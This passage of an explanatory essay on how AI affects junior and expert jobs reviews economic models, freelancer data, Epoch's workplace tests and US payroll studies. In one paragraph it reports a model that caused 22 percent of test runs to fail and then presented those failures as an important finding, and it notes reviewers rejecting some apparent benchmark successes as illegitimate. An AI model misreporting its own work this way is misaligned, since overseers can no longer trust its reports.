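The worked example covers headcount but not pay, and it doesn't let anyone change roles. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extended Garicano's model to AI and let both adjust. A person's knowledge $z$ is the share of problems she can solve alone. "Workers" try problems and take the ones they can't solve to a "solver", who spends a fraction $h$ of the time a worker spends on a problem. A solver can therefore support

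$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. In the firm above, a senior needs a third as long per problem as a junior and juniors fail on 30 percent of them, so $n$ is 1/(⅓ × 0.3), or 10.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and that firms can copy as often as their computing power allows. They assume that AI can acquire tacit knowledge because it learns from examples, without anyone having to write down the rules. The usual argument that AI won't reach expert work relies on AI being limited to codified knowledge, so it fails under this assumption.

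In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI with a worker's knowledge makes routine work cheap. Firms then want more solvers, the people who handle exceptions, so some workers move up into that role. As a similar case, they cite a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers reported that juniors did more client work and legal analysis after software took over document review. AI with a solver's knowledge instead makes expert help cheap, and the least knowledgeable solvers move down into routine work.

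The effects on pay are easiest to see with numbers. For their charts, Ide and Talamàs use a population with evenly distributed knowledge and set $h$ at one half. With these settings their formulas give the following pay, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| Problems a person can solve alone | No AI | AI solves 42.5% | AI solves 85% | AI solves all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
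| 90% | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A high-ranking expert who can solve 90 percent of problems earns 45 percent more with the weaker AI than she would without AI, but 10 percent less with the stronger one. The most knowledgeable person keeps her full gain until AI matches her, when her pay halves. Before then, as AI agents improve, each one requires her help less often and adds less to her income, but she can supervise more of them, and the two effects cancel out. The least knowledgeable people lose from weak AI because it competes with them, but gain from strong AI because it helps them.

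The main model has no unemployment because Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more problems than people and AI together can work on. In an extension, they drop this assumption, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The firm with 1,000 problems a week is closer to the extension. Most occupations probably fall between the two. For example, clients want more legal work than they buy today, but not an unlimited amount.

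The results also change if AI can only give advice. Such AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. Experts would rather have AI that works by itself and takes over their routine tasks. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to reconcile two sets of findings. In one study, an AI assistant made less-skilled customer-support agents much more productive and hardly affected experienced ones, while other studies suggest that AI complements skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones. Because the customer-support study tested AI that gives advice, it is of limited use for predicting what happens when a company hands the whole task to AI.

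### Expert and inexpert tasks

The last big wave of office automation affected middle-skilled workers before the least skilled. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow rules a programmer can write down. Greeting customers requires almost no training, but it wasn't routine in this sense because nobody could write a program for it. Mostly middle-skilled workers did routine tasks, as Ide and Talamàs note, which helps to explain why employment shifted towards both ends of the pay scale.

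This theory left a puzzle, because employment fell in occupations with many routine tasks but pay often rose. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, resolve it by looking at the tasks that remain. They compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers took over in large part between 1980 and 2018:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
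|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left problems that required training. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and its pay rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anyone could do those tasks, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell by 13 percent.

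The explanation assumes that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse, and that each worker must do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies for the job. If machines take over that task, less expert workers can qualify. If machines take over the easy tasks instead, workers spend more time on the hard ones.

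To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and linked them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations. The reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. Separately from the effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

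The evidence for their explanation of the job losses is weaker. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, so higher productivity alone can't shrink an occupation. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because customers needed only so much bookkeeping. Average pay could also have risen because employers kept their most skilled clerks.

If the theory is right, people at the top of an occupation can keep their jobs and still lose much of what made them valuable. Suppose AI takes over legal analysis and leaves lawyers to explain the results to clients. Many more people could do that work, so if licensing rules let them in, there might be more lawyers than before, earning less. The same tool can raise pay in one job and lower it in another, because drafting a standard contract may be the hardest part of a paralegal's job but one of the easiest parts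 of a partner's. Autor and Thompson argue in a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), that one technology can in this way raise the barriers to some elite occupations while opening up others.

In their formal model, experts also gain first and lose later. Automating tasks below a worker's level of expertise makes her more productive and raises her pay. Once automation covers all the expert tasks in her occupation, anyone can enter, and pay falls to the level of unskilled work. Employment in the occupation rises at first and shrinks only later, so headcounts would not show the damage in its early years.

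In this model, Autor and Thompson assume the pyramid's order, with automation advancing from less expert tasks to more expert ones, though they note that the general framework allows any order. Ide and Talamàs likewise give AI a single level of knowledge, and Drago and Laine assume that it moves from lower ranks to higher ones. These models show what would follow if AI learned easy work first, but finding out whether it does requires testing it on tasks of varying difficulty.

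### Where future experts come from

A firm that stops hiring juniors eventually runs out of seniors. Suppose one of the 10 seniors in the hierarchy example retires every two years. Without juniors to promote, the firm has five seniors left after a decade, and they can solve 150 hard problems a week. If AI still solves only problems up to difficulty 0.7, half of the 300 hard problems go unsolved, and the remaining seniors can ask for much higher pay. If AI has reached 0.85, only 150 hard problems are left, and the firm has exactly as many seniors as it needs. Whether it was a mistake to stop training people depends on how fast AI improves.

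The firm could train juniors anyway, but it has little incentive to pay for their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains why, using an argument from the economist Gary Becker. If a bank spends heavily to teach an analyst general skills, a rival can hire her as soon as she has them. Employers have avoided this problem by giving juniors work that brings in money while they learn. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. When AI does this work, the firm loses the income that paid for the lawyer's training.

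*The Pyramid Transformation* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes the traditional law firm as a pyramid in which many juniors subsidise fewer partners, so the structure finances careers as well as dividing labour. It suggests that firms might take the shape of an obelisk, a barbell, a diamond or a T once AI has automated the base. A diamond-shaped firm would be widest in the middle, so it would need to find many mid-level lawyers while having fewer juniors to promote.

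*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models how much AI can do before training stops being profitable. The answer depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above $e$, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the senior worker has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

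A simplified version of the model shows where $e$ comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $X$ a year, training lasts $T$ years and everyone discounts the future at a rate $r$. The trainee has no money to pay for lessons, so she pays with her work. After $t$ years she can produce $x_t$ and could leave to earn that amount elsewhere. She stays only if it is worth waiting for the rest of her training, which requires

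$$x_t \le X e^{-r(T-t)}.$$

The senior keeps whatever the trainee produces, so she teaches only as much as this limit allows. The senior's profit in today's money is $XTe^{-rT}$, which is largest when $T = 1/r$. With that $T$, the trainee produces $X/e$ at the start. If AI produces less than that, the trainee is useful from her first day and AI doesn't change the arrangement. If AI produces more, the senior first has to teach the trainee enough to produce more than AI, and can charge only for what remains.

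With a discount rate of 20 percent, training normally lasts five years. A ratio of 2 shortens it to about three and a half years, and a ratio of 1.2 shortens it to 11 months.

AI can also make experts more productive, which raises the ratio of their output to AI's own and gives seniors a reason to keep training people. "So it's a race between the two", Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026). Suppose AI alone produces 100 and a trained lawyer using it produces 300, a ratio of 3. If AI improves to 150 and the lawyer to 375, she produces a quarter more than before, but the ratio falls to 2.5 and training becomes less secure.

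In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) finds that training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In his model, novices become as skilled as the expert they work for, so places with the best experts are in high demand. When AI takes over routine tasks, these experts need fewer novices. The novices who miss out work for weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Total output rises at first because machines do routine work more efficiently and more experts are active, but more of the next generation has learned from weaker experts.

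For example, suppose 60 of 100 novices train with experts whose skill is 10 and the other 40 with experts whose skill is 6. The next generation's average skill is 8.4. If AI halves the number of training places with the better experts and the weaker experts train everyone else, the average drops to 7.2, though all 100 novices still have jobs and a count of entry-level employment would show no change.

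The novices would pay for a place with a better mentor, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend to them because a bank can't repossess skills. They can accept a lower wage, but not one below zero. They have only their labour to offer, which AI makes less valuable.

Ide also describes how AI could improve training. If it saves experts enough time to take on many more projects, the best experts may need more novices in total, even with fewer on each project. He thinks the early evidence fits the loss of places better, but concedes that nobody has tracked where the affected juniors went. There are only anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

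Interviews with software engineers in South Korea show how juniors can lose the work they would have learned from. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in March 2026. The seniors said that AI let them handle work they would once have given to newcomers, such as routine coding and first attempts at debugging. One start-up founder, who had begun his own career with this kind of menial work, had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won.

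The founder said he could judge AI's output because of his long experience, and "The next generation won't be in that position. Therefore, we are fine." The training problem may thus help people who are already senior, since a shortage of new experts protects them for as long as AI's output still needs expert checking. It doesn't help a graduate looking for a first job.

Yu and Moon recruited their 14 participants through personal and professional contacts, and they don't claim to show how common the pattern is. The juniors had not yet started their careers, so the evidence about workplaces comes only from the seniors. One senior disagreed with the rest. He said juniors at his large company did and learned much the same as before, except that they now had AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work at big employers, whereas a start-up gives each task to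 whoever can do it most cheaply.

A mid-sized company in the study deliberately kept some work for beginners. A newcomer there starts with a small change, such as adding a missing full stop, and takes it through review and release. The tasks then get larger, and nobody explains how to solve them. AI could add the full stop in seconds, so the task is in effect training. Yu and Moon compare this to aviation, where the US regulator urges airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand so that they don't lose the skill.

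AI might also make up for some of the training it takes away. Rajiv Arora, a technology executive at Wolters Kluwer, told the law panel that juniors might gain two years' worth of experience in six months by practising on artificial cases. Wales doubted it, because he thought lawyers learned by struggling at the job alongside people who had been through the same thing. One of the Korean students had taken two courses on similar material and used ChatGPT for one of them. He got the same grade in both but felt he had learned much more in the one without it. That is only one student's impression, and he used AI to finish assignments, whereas Arora was talking about using it to set them.

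## Does AI do worse on work that takes more expertise?

Newer AI systems can prove a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for 18 years and still produce a chart that a designer would reject. This conflicts with the pyramid model, in which the work that is hardest for people is also the hardest for AI. Early studies of language models seemed to support that model, because AI helped beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all, but the same results can be bad news for experts.

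### Novices and experts in the early experiments

The customer-support study that Ide and Talamàs discuss followed 5,179 agents at a company that sells business software. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published it in 2023. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour on average, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little, as *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, also notes.

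Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in writing. They gave 453 college-educated professionals two short tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. People who had done badly on the first task caught up with many of the others.

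*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a later customer service experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the 2023 results as consistent with AI spreading the practices of the more capable agents to everyone else. If so, the best agents gained little because much of the advice was based on what they already did, rather than because AI had only reached a beginner's level and had nothing to teach an expert. Their knowledge of how to calm an angry customer was largely tacit, but software could learn from the traces it left in thousands of chats. At Alibaba, there were also signs that AI disrupted the way top performers worked.

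A smaller gap in output between novices and experts could lower what experts earn. Suppose an experienced agent resolves three issues an hour and a beginner resolves two. An employer who pays for results will pay the experienced agent up to 50 percent more. If AI raises the beginner's output by 34 percent, to 2.68, and leaves the experienced agent's at three, the employer will pay her only up to 12 percent more. She has lost about three quarters of her premium, though her work is as good as before. Beginners' jobs are also at risk, because three beginners can now do the work that four did before.

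Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. When AI does the whole task instead of giving advice, an expert keeps earning more than a beginner only if she can improve on the AI's result more than the beginner can.

### Freelancers with good records

Upwork is a platform where clients hire freelancers, usually for short projects. Its records show what clients were willing to pay for, which the experiments couldn't. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared freelancers in occupations affected by the new AI tools with other freelancers, before and after the tools came out. Writing for Brookings, they estimated that freelancers in the affected occupations lost about 2 percent of their contracts and 5 percent of their earnings. They found no evidence that a history of good work protected freelancers.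 The top freelancers may even have lost more than the rest, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extended the comparison to March 2026 with 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. For each quarter, they used a freelancer's self-description, education and work history, reviews and ratings, and hourly rate to predict how many contracts that person would win. They measured how much each of these four kinds of information contributed to the prediction by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change each one made.

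After ChatGPT came out, contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7 percent relative to a category with no exposure. The three kinds of information about skill together contributed 7.8 percent less to the predicted number of contracts, while price contributed 1.1 percent more. Much of the drop for skill is automatic, because the contributions have to add up to the predicted number, which fell. But the fall in contracts can't explain why price came to matter more.

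Freelancers with stronger profiles also lost part of their lead. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample in two by how much work each person's profile had brought in before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead shrank by 6 percent more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10 percent more in the year to March 2026. That year, clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, by about 8 percent more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that clients treat workers as interchangeable and choose on price.

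Some of the narrowing may come from how contracts are counted. The study uses the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, so that it can include the many quarters in which a freelancer had none. On that scale, a one-tenth loss of work counts as a drop of 9.5 percent for a freelancer with ten contracts, but only about 5 percent for a freelancer with one. If AI took the same share of work from every translator, the stronger half would still appear to lose more. The shift towards cheaper freelancers is harder to explain this way, because cheap and expensive freelancers had more similar amounts of work at the start.

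Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the data. If weaker freelancers left more often, the study overstates how well the weaker half did. The stronger half still gets more work than the weaker half, so a good record still has some value. Even so, the pyramid model predicts that demand will shift towards experts as AI takes the simple work, and on Upwork it has, if anything, shifted away from them. The effect may be weaker in ordinary jobs, because an employer who has worked with someone for ten years knows far more about her than a client can learn from a profile.

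### Theorems and charts

In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, had the proof by the third day (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). The theorem establishes a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on a broad class of problems. OpenAI's publicly released model *GPT-6 Astra* scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and has helped solve other long-open problems.

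AI does not have a single level of ability, so a model that is strong in mathematics may still struggle with ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November results, none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

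In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may explain some of the other failures, since a model that can't recognise a better version is unlikely to revise its first attempt.

In an earlier round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about as much background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account, but only one attempt and no human help. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result.

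*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that AI models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it crammed so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while a designer at Epoch made a clean, simple one.

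The finding that no task passed is less decisive than it sounds. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the organisation has now partly automated that step. If tasks are removed as soon as AI can do them, AI will always fail the ones that remain. The sample is also small and comes from one employer, whose staff both set the standard and did the grading. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month.

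Other testers have noticed the same unevenness. The business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2 and asked it to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports finding no major errors in work he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but found none of them on its own. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

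A single score can't rank AI models, even within technical work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but came behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

### Speed and success by level of education

Records of everyday use cover a much wider range of work than Epoch's 11 tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report studied how people use its Claude models. Claude itself estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each request and how long the work would take without AI. The estimated speed-up was 9 times for requests at high-school level and 12 times at college level. So AI saved proportionally more time on work that takes more education, the opposite of what the pyramid model predicts.

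Claude also failed more often on complex work. It succeeded on 70 percent of the simplest requests and about 66 percent of college-level ones, according to UNLEASH (2026), a site for human-resources managers. The Decoder reports that the data came from a million conversations and a million automated requests in November 2025, and that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity growth after accounting for failures.

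A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a user tries AI first and does the whole task by hand if it fails. If the speed-up is $k$ and the success rate is $p$, the task takes on average

$$\frac{1}{k} + (1-p)$$

of the time it used to take. With a speed-up of 9 and a success rate of 70 percent, that is 0.11 + 0.30 = 0.41. With 12 and 66 percent, it is 0.08 + 0.34 = 0.42. Either way, the user works about 2.4 times as fast as before, so the higher failure rate almost exactly cancels the greater speed-up. This assumes that she notices every failure at once, which is probably less likely with difficult work.

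The figures have other weaknesses. People choose what to ask Claude, and they may bring it only the college-level tasks they expect it to manage. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, and no one checked most of the answers. The models are also a year old. Even so, a four-point difference between the simplest work and college-level work is small if expertise is supposed to be the main obstacle.

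### Better predictors than human difficulty

Other properties of a task could explain where AI succeeds, including whether a computer can check the result quickly and whether the instructions contain everything a worker needs to know. The table compares six tasks on these two properties.

| Task | Difficulty for people | Automatic check? | Complete instructions? | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
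| Proving the 2008 conjecture | Open for 18 years | Yes | Yes | Proof by the third day |
| Winning a strategy video game, basic level | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Best models win over 90% of runs |
| Winning the same game, hardest level | Top players win about 85% of runs | Yes | Yes | Best model wins 20% |
| Inventing a method for training AI | Research level | Yes, but slow and costly | Mostly | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
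| Making a basic chart | Easy | No | Mostly | Usually acceptable on the first try |
| Designing a chart in Epoch's style | Routine for a designer | No | No | Too cluttered to use |

Whether a program can check the work predicts AI's performance better than difficulty does. If difficulty alone mattered, AI would do worst on the conjecture and nearly best on the designer's chart. Developers can train a model on a huge number of problems if a program can score the answers, and a model that can test its own work can keep trying until an answer passes. Mathematicians can have a computer verify a formal proof line by line, and programmers can run their code. No program can tell whether a chart is clear or a poetry course is fun.

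An automatic check isn't enough by itself, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars on computing, but achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's improvement. One reason may be that each attempt requires an expensive experiment, while a model can test a line of code in seconds. An automatic check isn't always necessary either. Clients were quick to use chatbots for writing and translation. No program can grade this work reliably, but developers had enormous amounts of text to train on.

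Incomplete instructions explain many of the failures that checking doesn't. A conjecture states the whole problem, and so does the written case in a test of medical diagnosis, where AI has also outscored experts. But Epoch's designers know things about its readers and its taste that they have never put into words. A new employee wouldn't know these things either, but could ask a colleague or show someone a draft, which the rules of Epoch's test didn't allow. Some of the failures may therefore come more from having to do the work in one attempt than from poor judgement. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still didn't identify what they had in common.

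Task length is another candidate. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If that pace has continued since March, the best models would now have time horizons of around 50 hours. METR can't easily confirm this because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, its tests contain few tasks that the latest models fail. The tasks also cover only research and software engineering, and on those longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

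The length of a task mattered when models were weaker. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found that demand for freelancers in easily replaced skills fell most for jobs of one to three weeks. Length explains less about the current failures. A designer needs far less than 12 hours to make a chart, and the proof of the conjecture took AI days of work. Length also differs from expertise, since checking 5,000 invoices against their orders takes a long time but little training.

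Physical presence matters in a nurse's or an electrician's work, but it can't explain why AI fails at one computer task and succeeds at another, or distinguish junior office workers from senior ones. Robots are also improving. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 percent on a robotics test on which the previous best was 20 percent.

On this evidence, whether a task has both quick checking and complete instructions predicts AI's results better than how hard the task is for people. Difficulty still matters within one kind of work. In *Slay the Spire*, the video game in the table, GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of its runs at the basic level but only 17 percent at the hardest, although the rules are the same and the result is equally clear. The pyramid model is wrong about different kinds of work, such as a proof and a chart, because AI won't necessarily take longer to learn the one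 that requires more training.

Unwritten knowledge exists at every level of an office. A tax specialist who answers written questions from published rules may rely on it less than a receptionist who knows which clients hate to wait. But senior people tend to have more of it, so junior jobs could still disappear first, even if the difficulty of the work mattered little. Firms can also capture unwritten knowledge. A firm that records its meetings and keeps its old drafts is collecting the same kind of material from which the customer-support assistant learned how the best agents worked.

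### The occupations that AI start-ups target

Where investors put their money suggests which tasks companies are trying to automate. *Follow the money* (2024), published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2026, measures this using start-ups funded by Y Combinator, a well-known American investor in young technology companies. The paper used a language model to assess, from each AI start-up's description, whether its product could replace some or all of the tasks in a given occupation. An occupation's score is the share of start-ups for which the answer was yes. If 50 out of 1,000 start-ups were building something that could do part of an accountant's work, accountants would score 0.05.

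Occupations that involve much routine organisation, such as office management and data analysis, score high. Judges and surgeons score low, even though older measures of AI exposure rate many highly skilled professions as strongly exposed. At first sight this seems to fit the pyramid, with start-ups targeting work at the base rather than the top.

But the scores measure commercial interest, and *Follow the money* itself warns against reading them as a measure of how much labour AI could save. A founder choosing a product thinks about how many customers there are, how easily they can buy it and who will sue if it goes wrong. Millions of people do office administration, and their employers can try new software without permission. There are far fewer judges, and no start-up can sell a court a replacement for one, so judges would score low however well AI reasoned about the law.

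The index can also understate exposure. It covers the customers of one investor's start-ups and leaves out general-purpose models like Claude and ChatGPT, which people can use for almost any desk work without a specialised product. A profession that few start-ups target may still be losing work to ordinary chatbots, as translators on Upwork did. Where law or liability keeps start-ups away, exposure could rise quickly if the rules changed, even without any improvement in AI.

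## Employment of junior and senior workers since ChatGPT

Junior jobs could disappear first even if AI doesn't learn easy tasks before hard ones, because the easiest way for an employer to cut staff is to stop hiring beginners. Since late 2022, employment has fallen among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, and it is even less clear whether the older workers' jobs are safe.

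### Payroll records by age

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used part of the records of ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ over 26 million people. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The study started much of the debate about AI and entry-level jobs, and its August 2026 revision adds almost a year of data.

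Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025.

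Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so a boom in hiring young home health aides, for example, would widen it even if AI had no effect. The number of jobs affected is also small. According to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, updated monthly from similar ADP data, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7.4 percent of workers in November 2022. About 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations, so an 11 percent fall in their employment there amounts to just under half a percent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss.

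The gap narrows quickly with age. The table's first two columns of results compare employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. The last column shows how much employment changed for each standard deviation of automating use, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured from people's requests to Anthropic's Claude. All figures are in percentage points.

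| Age | Gap in growth | Gap adjusted for education | Change with automating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 | −9.8 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.6 |

Chance could easily explain every figure except those for the youngest workers and the −3.6 for the next group, and the −9.1 is borderline. But the problem may extend past age 25. In the sample of firms that goes back only to 2021, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was 7.4 points, too large to be explained by chance. The dashboard shows faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

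Employers mostly produced the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

Young people's employment fell most where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people commonly used it to complement their own work, and among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew by 2.4 points more for each standard deviation increase in complementary use. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use Claude.

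Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge mainly by the schooling an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds, but the result for young people does not. Since the measure of codified knowledge is largely a measure of schooling, these data can't show whether AI is replacing what colleges teach or the job market for graduates has worsened for some other reason.

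### Doubts about the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for education cuts the gap for the youngest workers from 18 points to 9, but this change is hard to interpret. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, so if the pandemic left students with a worse education, part of the unadjusted gap would reflect that rather than AI. But if AI is best at the kind of work graduates learn to do, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. A problem specific to graduates can't explain the whole gap, because young people's employment also fell in the most exposed occupations among those where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree.

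Part of the decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations predates ChatGPT. Their employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has fallen about 30 since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 need a different explanation, but AI need not have been the cause from the start. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for each firm's overall change in employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that these controlled estimates have since become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

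National surveys show a much smaller gap than the ADP data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The ADP figures are therefore more reliable for typical white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

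Government records also support the general pattern, though they cover industries rather than occupations. *You're (not) Hired* finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out. It too finds some shifts in trend that date from the start of the pandemic.

### Interest rates and remote work

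Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that economic forces such as rising interest rates may explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When borrowing costs more, firms postpone hiring, and first-time job seekers suffer most because they have no job to stay in.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity narrows the gap for the youngest workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This is fairly weak evidence because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old. *You're (not) Hired* uses a different method and estimates that interest rates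 could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

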